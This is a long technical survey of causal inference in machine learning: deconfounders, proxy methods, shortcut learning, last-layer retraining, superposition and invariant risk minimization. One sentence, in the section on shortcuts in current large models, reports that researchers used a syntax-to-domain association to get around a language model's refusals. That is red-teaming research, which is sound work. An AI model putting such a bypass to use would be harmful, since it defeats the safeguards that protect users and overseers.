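Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, criticized the reasoning behind the method. A variable that makes the causes independent of each other needn't make them independent of how the patients would have fared anyway. Suppose that two useless treatments are each given independently to half of the patients, and that the patients who would have recovered anyway are exactly those who get one treatment but not both. A factor model finds no pattern among the treatments, so it adjusts for nothing, and taking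 exactly one treatment seems to cure everybody.

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the counterexamples violate their assumptions, which they restated more precisely. The variable that separates the causes must also remove the confounding for all the causes taken together, and the causes must determine it exactly. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these assumptions are enough for the factor model to capture the confounder, but objected that they also make the original theorems meaningless, because the theorems involve quantities such as the average revenue of a cast in a genre where that cast never appears.

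Wang and Blei acknowledge that an exactly determined confounder violates overlap for the full set of causes, and they rely on further assumptions to get around this. One of their theorems assumes that the confounder and the causes don't interact. Others apply only to narrower questions, such as the effects of some of the causes. In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Imai and Jiang (2019) praise the approach for opening up a new area of research but warn that such restrictions may severely limit where it applies. The critics are right that having many causes doesn't by itself make up for a missing confounder, and Wang and Blei agree that researchers who use the method still need to try to measure confounders. In an earlier reply, Wang and Blei (2019) also advised against using it when the causes influence each other, as in a time series.

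Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, compared the deconfounder with an ordinary regression of revenue on the cast. The substitute confounder is calculated from the cast, so it adds no new information to the regression. They proved that under the deconfounder's assumptions, which require each confounder to affect an ever-growing number of causes, the ordinary regression also approaches the right answer. When they repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, neither method was reliably better.

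On the real film data, both methods gave absurd results. They ranked the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears in Marvel films for about 200 seconds in total, above 900 other actors. By their estimates, his cameos increased revenue more than eightfold and earned $15.5 billion. Adjusting for the films' budgets gave far more plausible estimates. Budget affects the casting of many actors at once, so it is the kind of confounder the deconfounder was supposed to find.

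Later versions of the idea replace the general claim with more specific assumptions. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) proves that the effects of many treatments can be determined if the confounder takes finitely many values and the treatment and outcome models have certain known forms. *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies sequences of decisions and assumes that each hidden confounder belongs either to one sequence or to one point in time. This assumption makes it possible to estimate the confounders even if the treatments don't determine them exactly.

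### Networks that learn the adjustment without the confounder

In the example of the two clerks, a score of 50% for every image the night clerk assigned to hospital A gave the right answer, although nobody worked out where any image came from. Statisticians call this kind of score a bridge function. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) points out that this approach can determine the effect of a treatment but generally leaves the distribution of the hidden variable unknown. The network only has to learn the bridge function, which is an easier task than the CEVAE's.

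Finding the bridge function is still difficult because small errors in the data can produce large errors in the function. *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (2025) uses generative models to improve the estimate. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) combines a bridge for the outcome with one for the treatment, so the result can still be right if one of them is wrong. This doesn't protect against invalid proxies.

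Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) trained one network to handle many datasets in *ProximalFM*. They generated artificial tables from random structural causal models designed to contain valid proxies, and could calculate the true effects for each table. Without further training, the network reads a new table in which the user has labelled the proxies and other columns, and returns a probability distribution for the effect on a person with given characteristics.

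The researchers tested it on 288 partly simulated datasets. The ordinary columns and the hidden confounder came from real data, and they generated the proxies, treatments and outcomes. It was competitive throughout, with the clearest advantage when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. But when the relations were also nonlinear, its estimates were about as accurate as assigning everybody the same average effect. Its uncertainty ranges were too narrow on these datasets, and this got worse as the tables grew. On a physical laboratory device with a known causal structure, methods that don't use the proxy theory did better, although this test covered only 12 configurations.

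The network learned from tables designed to have valid proxies, so it will treat the proxies in any new table as valid too. Even in their artificial tables, Muller and colleagues couldn't strictly guarantee that the proxies carried enough information about the confounder.

In *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, the network also has to find the proxies. The paper's method, PCL-U, trains three encoders on the recorded columns. One learns features that predict only the treatment, another learns features that predict only the outcome, and the third learns features that predict both.

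The conditions that proxies have to meet are slightly different from these, because they apply with the confounder held fixed. The day clerk's guess is a valid proxy, but it predicts illness because hospital A has more ill patients. Penalising an encoder for predicting the outcome could therefore remove the information about the confounder that makes a proxy useful. The paper acknowledges that its training objectives can't verify the actual conditions because the confounder is unobserved.

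PCL-U did well in simulations where valid proxies were hidden among the columns. With a two-dimensional confounder, its average error was 0.037, compared with 0.065 for a similar method that was given the proxies. With an eight-dimensional confounder and only four dimensions for each set of proxies, its error rose to 0.210. PCL-U also had the lowest errors on IHDP, a popular benchmark based on a study of premature infants. But as Rissanen and Marttinen explain, the benchmark's outcomes come directly from the recorded columns, so low error there is weak evidence that a method can handle hidden confounding.

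### Compression can hide a confounder that was measured

In some datasets, the confounders are probably all present but spread over thousands of columns or pages of notes. An analyst can then train a network to compress the data into a short representation and adjust for that. However, the compression may discard part of a confounder.

Suppose that doctors record how severe a disease is and prescribe a useless drug more often to patients who are more seriously ill:

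| Severity | Patients | Share given the drug | Death rate, with or without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
| Severe | 1,000 | 80% | 40% |

Of the patients who took the drug, 29.3% died, compared with 17.3% of the others, so the drug looks harmful by 12 percentage points. Adjusting for all three levels correctly gives an effect of zero. Suppose that a network's representation merges mild and moderate cases. In the merged group, 120 of the 700 patients who took the drug died (17.1%), as did 180 of the 1,300 who didn't (13.8%). Averaged over all patients, the useless drug then seems to raise the death rate by 2.2 points. More patients wouldn't remove this error, because merging the levels leaves a measured confounder partly unmeasured. Melnychuk and colleagues call this representation-induced confounding bias.

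Some methods add to the risk by training the representation to look alike for treated and untreated patients, so that the groups are comparable. Severity is what distinguishes the groups, so discarding it is an easy way to make them look alike. In the extreme case, a representation that is identical for every patient is perfectly balanced but brings back the full error of 12 points. The representation is usually also trained to predict the outcome, which favours keeping severity, so the result depends on the weight given to each goal.

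Compressing the data to even a single number does no harm if that number is the true probability of getting the drug, which here differs at each level of severity. But nobody knows these probabilities for real patients, and *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* points out that representation-learning methods provide no way to verify whether they have captured all the confounding.

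### When the treatment and the confounder are in the same text

Keeping as much information as possible causes a different problem when the treatment is itself a property of the text or image. Suppose we want to know whether mentioning a legal commitment makes a political argument more persuasive. The argument's tone and its other claims are confounders, because they may accompany the mention and also affect readers. A detailed representation of the text captures all of these, but it also captures whether the text mentions the commitment. Texts with the same representation then either all mention it or all don't, so we can't compare texts that mention it with otherwise similar texts that don't.

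Even a partial failure of overlap can cause trouble. Many estimators weight each text by one divided by the probability of its treatment value. If the representation implies a 99% chance that a text mentions the commitment and the text doesn't, that text counts as 100 texts, so a few such texts can determine the result.

The same thing happened with the scanner mark in the X-rays. The problem is smaller when the treatment is recorded separately, for example when a table lists the drug and only the confounders have to come from a patient's notes. Even then, overlap fails if the notes show which drug was prescribed.

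So the representation has to include the confounders but leave out the treatment. In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) try to learn such a representation from a generative model. They analyse an experiment on American attitudes to the 2019 Hong Kong protests, in which about 4,000 people read short texts assembled at random from several arguments. The treatment was a sentence about the United States' commitment to Hong Kong's autonomy. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should support the protesters.

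Nakamura and Imai prompt an open generative model to reproduce each text and extract the model's internal representation of it. Since the model generates the text from this representation, it should contain everything in the text that could matter. A second network then compresses the representation into a small set of confounding features for each sentence. Nakamura and Imai call these features a "deconfounder", but they derive them from the content of a text, not from patterns among many treatments as Wang and Blei do. Further models use the features to estimate the readers' responses and the probability that each sentence contains the treatment.

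The main assumption is that someone could change the treatment without changing the sentence's confounding features. This is plausible when the treatment is the presence of a particular argument. It fails when the treatment is a text's ideological orientation, because changing that would also change its rhetoric and content. Nakamura and Imai recommend defining the treatment broadly enough to include whatever must change with it. The assumption also implies that every treatment value can occur with every combination of confounding features, so analysts can use this implication to check whether a learned representation is faulty.

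Longer texts create a further overlap problem, because the earlier sentences can almost determine what comes next. Nakamura and Imai therefore estimate what would happen if the treatment became more or less likely at a given point, rather than what would happen if every text had it there. For example, doubling the odds of a mention would raise a probability of 50% to about 67%, but leave a probability of zero unchanged. This avoids conclusions about texts that could never occur, but doesn't answer the original all-or-nothing question.

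In simulations, the method recovered the true effects and its confidence intervals were reliable. In the Hong Kong data, the effect of the argument depended on its position in the text. The experiment assigned texts to readers at random, but most collections of text lack this randomization. If people choose their own reading, their existing opinions may influence both which texts they see and how they respond, and a representation of the text alone might not capture those opinions.

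### Vision systems that announce causal adjustment

Some image-recognition systems have an adjustment formula built into the network that is meant to remove confounding. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites several that use back-door adjustment for tasks such as outlining objects in pictures.

A system that averages over the confounder's values needs a list of them. A common way to build the list is to average the network's features over all training examples of each object class and store the averages in a "confounder dictionary", with one entry for boats, one for birds and so on. The network combines these entries with the features of the current image before making its prediction.

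This differs from real back-door adjustment in two ways. The less serious is a shortcut in the calculation. The formula requires a separate prediction for each entry and then an average of those predictions, but these systems often average the entries first and make a single prediction. The two results agree only if the prediction is linear in the entries. For example, if two equally common entries give scores of 0 and 4, their probabilities are 50% and 98.2%, and the correct average is 74.1%. Averaging the scores first gives 2, which converts to a probability of 88.1%.

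Treating class averages as the confounder is a more serious problem. In the two-hospital collection, the classes would be "ill" and "healthy". Of the 500 X-rays of ill patients, 400 come from hospital A, so the average "ill" features would mix signs of disease with signs of that hospital. The dictionary's entries would represent values of the outcome instead of a common cause, and neither hospital would have an entry. A dictionary of other objects in a scene is more reasonable, because a visible table may be a clue to where a photograph was taken. But it leaves out the photographer, the camera and how people selected the pictures. No mathematical result shows that a larger dictionary would approach the right adjustment.

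Li and colleagues use front-door adjustment to try to avoid listing confounders. The network's features are the step between the image and its label, like tar in the smoking example. The formula requires the probability of a label given one image's features and a different image. Li and colleagues estimate it by taking a training step on the second image and reading the updated network's prediction for the first. They simplify the calculation with a Taylor expansion and replace the full training set with a sample of images drawn from clusters.

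The Taylor expansion and the sampling are approximations that more computation could improve. But the training step replaces a probability in the world with the behaviour of a network during training, with no guarantee that the two are close. That probability is also undefined in most cases, because overlap fails here too. A fixed network always produces the same features from a given image, so the features of one image never occur together with a different image unless the two images share them.

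The comparison with tar also fails because the network computes its features after someone has labelled the picture, so the features can't have caused the label. They do cause the network's prediction, but the confounder in the photographs affects that prediction only through the pixels, so front-door adjustment has no hidden common cause to remove.

Li and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy on four benchmarks that test whether a classifier works on new kinds of images. This result is useful for engineering, but it doesn't show that the method removed confounding. They note that their procedure is closely related to MAML, an existing training method that also updates a network on some examples before evaluating it on others. They conclude that MAML learns causal features, but the similarity is just as good a reason to think that the improvement comes from the training procedure,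 not from front-door adjustment.

Accuracy on images from the same source as the training data is even weaker evidence, because a model can raise it by using a confounded feature, such as the hospital in the pneumonia study. A better test would vary the strength of a known confounder, as Zech and colleagues did, and check whether the system's predictions stay the same. For a confounder dictionary, one could also replace the entries with random vectors of the same size. If the accuracy gain remained, it couldn't have come from adjusting for what the entries represent.

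## Why do networks mix causal and spurious features?

A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals will tend to use both the state of the lungs and signs of which hospital took the image, because each improves its predictions. We can call such a network a mixed predictor because it relies on both causal and spurious features. This differs from an entangled representation, in which one coordinate or direction responds to several properties.

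A network can use both causal and spurious features to make a prediction without entangling them in its representation. If it represents the lungs and the hospital separately and combines them only in its last step, engineers can correct the predictor by changing the weights in that step. This is harder if a single direction in the representation encodes both.

### When the spurious feature gives the best predictions

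Suppose a clinic wants to predict the severity of an infection, Y, from the amount of virus a patient was exposed to, X1, and the patient's temperature reading, X2. All three are in the same arbitrary units:

Y = X1 + noise of variance 4

X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

Exposure causes the infection, so X1 is a causal feature. The infection causes the fever, so X2 is a spurious feature that predicts severity without causing it. Training minimizes the average squared error, which gives weights of 0.2 for X1 and 0.8 for X2. The difference between Y and the prediction is then 0.2 times the first noise term minus 0.8 times the second. With noise variances of 4 and 1, the average squared error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8.

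| Predictor | Error with the original thermometer | Error with a worse thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 4 |
| X2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 | 0.8 | 6.56 |

The last column is for a clinic whose thermometer adds noise of variance 10. The mixed predictor's error rises to 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 10 = 6.56, which is worse than using exposure alone. Changing X2 directly also makes the prediction wrong. If a drug lowers the reading by 5 units without treating the infection, the predicted severity falls by 4 units, though the patient is just as ill.

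For data of this kind, *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) gives the best weight on the cause as the variance of the spurious feature's noise divided by the sum of the two noise variances. Here that is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Training therefore favours the spurious feature more as the link between cause and label gets noisier.

The training has worked correctly here, since a predictor that used only the cause would have five times the error at the first clinic. To prefer that predictor, someone has to know that the thermometer may change or have data from clinics where it differs. Methods such as invariant risk minimization rely on such data.

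In what researchers call shortcut learning, a network learns a rule that works on its training data but fails when circumstances change. Shortcuts are common in ordinary image collections. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) mention in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a kind of fish, show someone holding the fish.

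### The pull towards simple features

In the clinic example, the spurious feature was more accurate than the causal one. But a network may rely on a spurious feature even when a causal one is equally accurate, because training tends to favour "simple" features. One definition of a simple feature is a direction along which the activations vary a lot.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two features that each separate two classes perfectly in the training data. The spurious feature is 5 for one class and −5 for the other, while the causal feature is 1 and −1. The classifier's score, a weighted sum of the features, must be at least 1 for the first class and at most −1 for the second. Many weights satisfy this, but training usually leads to small ones, either because of an explicit penalty on large weights or because of how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, behaves. The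 weights with the smallest sum of squares are 5/26 for the spurious feature and 1/26 for the causal one. The spurious feature then supplies 25/26 of the score, or about 96%, only because its values are larger.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) proves that linear probes favour the directions with the most variance. It suggests whitening the activations before fitting the probe. Whitening transforms the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. It doesn't require knowing which features are spurious.

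Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the group of images where the classifier did worst in Waterbirds, a popular test in which the background of a photograph is the spurious feature. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious feature is the presence of words like "never". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be simple in this sense, and that a classifier may even need them. So whitening is useful only if the high-variance directions are the spurious ones.

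### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

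A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly and every waterbird on land incorrectly. Average accuracy would hide this failure, so researchers also report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Sagawa and colleagues took a network pretrained on other photographs and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds in the usual way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but didn't learn a rule that worked for new exceptions. Its average test accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

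When training stopped after one pass through the images, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if the network learned the background first, but landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, which probably contributed.

Their remedy was to train the network to reduce its error on whichever group it was doing worst on. Combined with early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. This method requires a label for the background of every training image, and nobody can label a spurious feature they don't know about.

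### Retraining only the last layer

Networks could do poorly on Waterbirds because they never learned to recognise the birds properly, or because they did but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing networks the birds on a plain grey background. One network scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had therefore learned features that distinguish the birds.

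They then kept all the layers of a trained network except the last, which computes the prediction as a weighted sum of activations. They trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, again weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped as much with the common combinations.

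These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some bird features there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, one above the other. The top image, an easily recognised 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom image was harder to recognise and determined the label. When the top image matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a new last layer could predict the label from the bottom image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. When the match was perfect, this still worked well if the bottom image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. If the spurious feature is perfectly reliable and much simpler than the causal one, the network may not learn the causal feature well.

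Retraining also doesn't discover which features are causal. People supply that knowledge when they decide which combinations to balance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining sometimes seemed to help even without a balanced dataset. They found that it helped when the new images were better balanced than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. Their experiments didn't support the explanation they had suspected, that ordinary training distorts the activations for images the network has seen and that using new images avoids this. The clinic example leads us to expect no improvement when the balance is the same, because 0.2 and 0.8 are still the best weights on data where the fever reading is still reliable.

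### When the causal feature is no longer separable

Noise in the data can limit how well retraining the last layer works. Suppose the clinic's network passes only one number to its last layer. After training, this number will be proportional to 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2, where X1 is exposure and X2 is the thermometer reading. If the thermometer then breaks, its readings become pure noise, with a variance of 1. A new last layer can only rescale the number it receives, so scaling it up to recover exposure also amplifies the noise. If exposure has a variance of 16, the lowest mean squared error that retraining can reach is 12, compared with 4 from exposure alone.

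If we swap the two noise variances, so that the causal link has variance 1 and the thermometer has variance 4, the trained number is 0.8 X1 + 0.2 X2. After the thermometer breaks, retraining reaches an error of about 1.25, close to the best possible value of 1.

Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks with more capacity. Retraining comes close to the best possible error when the causal feature has much less noise than the spurious one, but its error can be far higher when the causal feature has much more noise. They confirmed the pattern with the paired images. When the causal feature was noisier, training on the data made the network's activations less useful for retraining than they were at the start. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird always matches the label, while the background fails to match it 5% of the time. A disease that doctors often misdiagnose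 would be less favourable because the label would often not match the causal feature.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch on the nearby skin, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. To get a balanced set for retraining and testing, they digitally added patches to some of the malignant images.

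| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network detects many more of the cancers, but patches still seem to affect its predictions. A classifier that ignored patches should be about equally accurate on malignant images with and without an added patch, but this network's accuracy differs by almost 13 points. Since accuracy is higher with a patch in both classes, the network may be using some difference between real and added patches.

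Le and colleagues also mapped the image regions that activated individual neurons (coordinates of a layer's activations) in the second-to-last layer. Some neurons responded only to the patch, and retraining gave them a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. But retraining kept some neurons that responded to both. Their maps highlighted the lesion when it was alone and the patch when there was one. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate. If the maps are accurate, a new last layer can't assign separate weights to the lesion and the patch within such a neuron, although it might be able to cancel the patch using other neurons.

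### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Two properties can still be separable when the same neuron responds to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two properties stored along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both properties, but rotating the coordinates separates the properties without loss.

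Rotation isn't enough if the directions themselves overlap. This has to happen when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. (A "feature" here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether it is causal or spurious in the world.)

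Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Storing features in overlapping directions causes errors mainly when several are active at once, so storing more features adds less error when each one is rarely active.

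Here is an example with numbers. A layer with two dimensions represents disease in the direction (1, 0) and a scanner mark in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1. To read the disease feature, we multiply the activations by (1, 0) coordinate by coordinate and add up the results:

| Present in the image | Activations | Reading for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | (1, 0) | 1 |
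| Mark | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |

A healthy patient with a mark gets a disease reading of 0.6. We might try to solve this by erasing the mark, which means removing everything that lies along its direction. But the disease direction has a component of 0.6 along the mark's direction, so erasing that changes (1, 0) to

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The reading for disease falls from 1 to 0.64, so erasing the mark has removed 36% of it.

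With only two features, we can separate the disease from the mark by reading the disease with (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). The result is 1 for the disease and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the mark. Overlap alone therefore doesn't make features inseparable, but this correction requires knowing both directions. It also stops working when there are more features than dimensions. If the layer also represents the patient's age in the direction (0, 1), the corrected reading gives −0.75 for age. No weighted sum of the two coordinates can respond to the disease while ignoring both the mark and the age.

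A nonlinear readout can sometimes recover features better than a linear one. In another example from Shi and colleagues, one number stores two features, with +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If we read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, we are right unless both are present, when they cancel to zero as if neither were there. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur together in only 0.25%. The best linear readout explains just half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A property may therefore be present even when a linear classifier fails to find it.

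The assumption that features rarely occur together fits causal and spurious features poorly, because a feature usually becomes a shortcut by occurring with the cause. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied superposition with correlated features, using small models that compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The models arranged features by which ones tend to be active together, so the overlap between them often helped instead of adding noise. Similarly, a network might store disease and the scanner mark in overlapping directions because, in its training data, disease is more likely when the mark is present. The correlation that rewards a mixed predictor would then also encourage an entangled representation. So far, this is only a plausible extension of the results on text.

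Researchers are also unsure how much superposition large networks contain. They choose the features in the small models and can look up their directions, but they have to estimate both in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several properties because of rotation, redundancy left over from training, or superposition, and that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

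### Do current large models still use shortcuts?

Most results on Waterbirds and similar tests come from networks that are small and old by current standards. Larger models train on far more varied data, which should make some shortcuts less reliable, but studies from 2025 still found many shortcuts in these models.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images on 124 spurious patterns from real photographs. Even state-of-the-art models frequently relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns it didn't include, so the models had learned something more general than those particular examples, but their overall performance fell. This fits the clinic example, where a predictor that ignores the fever reading does worse wherever the thermometer works.

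Shortcuts in text can be harder to notice than a background in a photograph. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate the grammatical pattern of a sentence with a subject area, and do worse when a familiar pattern appears in a different area. The researchers also used this association to get around a model's refusals. The results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the correlation. They also didn't test models that reason step by step before answering.

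*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links spurious correlations to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It finds that these correlations lead models to give false answers with high confidence, so detection methods often miss these answers. The paper first shows this in a controlled experiment with artificial data, then confirms that spurious correlations also weaken detection in existing models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.

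Higher benchmark scores don't show that newer models have stopped using shortcuts, because the tests may contain the same correlations the shortcuts rely on. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) raises this problem for tests of causal reasoning. It cites work that greatly improved accuracy by training models on artificial causal problems but didn't check whether the models had learned to reason or had found a pattern in how the problems were generated.

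None of these results shows how often large models rely on spurious features overall. Researchers tested for particular correlations they had thought of or found, and several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5. But training still rewards a larger model for using any feature that improves its predictions.

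## Does training on varied environments isolate the causal features?

Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, countries or years. Sources count as separate environments if some relations between the variables differ across them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that engineers usually shuffle the sources together, which destroys the information about which correlations were stable. In their example, cows stand on grass in 80% of cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies, but cows have the same shape in both countries. A network trained to use only stable relations might therefore learn to ignore the grass, even if nobody labelled the backgrounds.

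This idea relies on the principle that the relation between a label and its direct causes should stay the same when other parts of the system change, whereas spurious relations may shift. In the clinic example, if the model uses only exposure, the best weight is 1 with either thermometer. If it uses both exposure and temperature, switching to the worse thermometer raises the best weight on exposure from 0.2 to about 0.71 and lowers the best weight on temperature from 0.8 to about 0.29.

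### Testing for a fixed relation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this principle into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. In its linear form, it assumes that the target Y in each environment e follows

Y^e = μ + X^e γ + ε^e

Here X is the list of recorded variables, μ is a constant, and γ gives each variable's weight, which is zero unless the variable is a direct cause. The noise ε is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The recorded variables themselves can have any distribution. The method has three steps:

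1. For each subset of the variables, test whether one set of weights fits every environment and leaves errors with the same distribution.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The analyst chooses how often the true set of causes may fail the test by chance, for example 5% of the time. When the true set passes, every variable the method returns is a real cause, because the method returns only variables that appear in every subset that passes, and the true set is one of those subsets.

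Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the test rejected the empty subset, the hypothesis that none of the recorded genes is a cause. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, which made YPL273W a plausible cause.

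The method often returns no variables. If all the environments are alike, the empty subset also passes, so no variable appears in every remaining subset. The analyst doesn't have to know what changed between environments, but must assume that none of those changes affected the target directly or through a hidden confounder.

Testing every subset is impractical for images. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and each additional variable doubles that number. Images also don't come with named variables to test.

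### Letting a network find the stable properties

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), in which the network learns the stable properties itself. They divide the network into a representation Φ and a classifier w that makes predictions from it. If R^e is the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment

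For the usual measures of error, this condition means that the average label for a given value of Φ is the same in every environment. A representation of the grass would not meet the condition, because the best classifier for the second country would rely on the grass more than the best classifier for the first does.

Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again whenever the representation changed. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

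minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the output of the whole network, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If the slope isn't zero in some environment, scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the error there. λ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes a nonzero slope.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random 25% of the labels, and then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

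A rule based on the digit is therefore right 75% of the time everywhere, while a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Suppose the two labels, the two groups of digits and the two colours are each coded as +1 and −1, and error is half the squared difference between output and label. Given the digit, the average label is +0.5 or −0.5 in both training environments. A network that outputs these values has a slope of zero in both, so its penalty is zero. Given the colour, the average label is ±0.6 in the first environment and ±0.8 in the second. A network that outputs the midpoint, ±0.7, has slopes of +0.07 and −0.07.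 According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a λ of about 91,257, which would turn these small slopes into a penalty of about 900, while the errors are below 1.

The way λ was chosen is a weakness of the experiment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across all environments, including the test environment, was highest. The test data, with its reversed colours, therefore helped to select the network it was meant to evaluate. An engineer preparing a system for an unknown hospital has no data from that hospital to use in this way.

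### How many environments are enough?

Two training environments were enough for Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. With more spurious features, some combination of them may look stable by accident. Suppose that two properties of an X-ray, the strength of a scanner mark and the brightness, differ between ill and healthy patients by these amounts on average, with the same independent noise everywhere:

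| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mark + brightness | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Each property's relation to illness differs between hospitals 1 and 2, but their sum has the same relation to illness at both. A network trained on these two hospitals could use the sum without being penalized, and would do badly at hospital 3. Adding hospital 3 to the training data would expose the problem.

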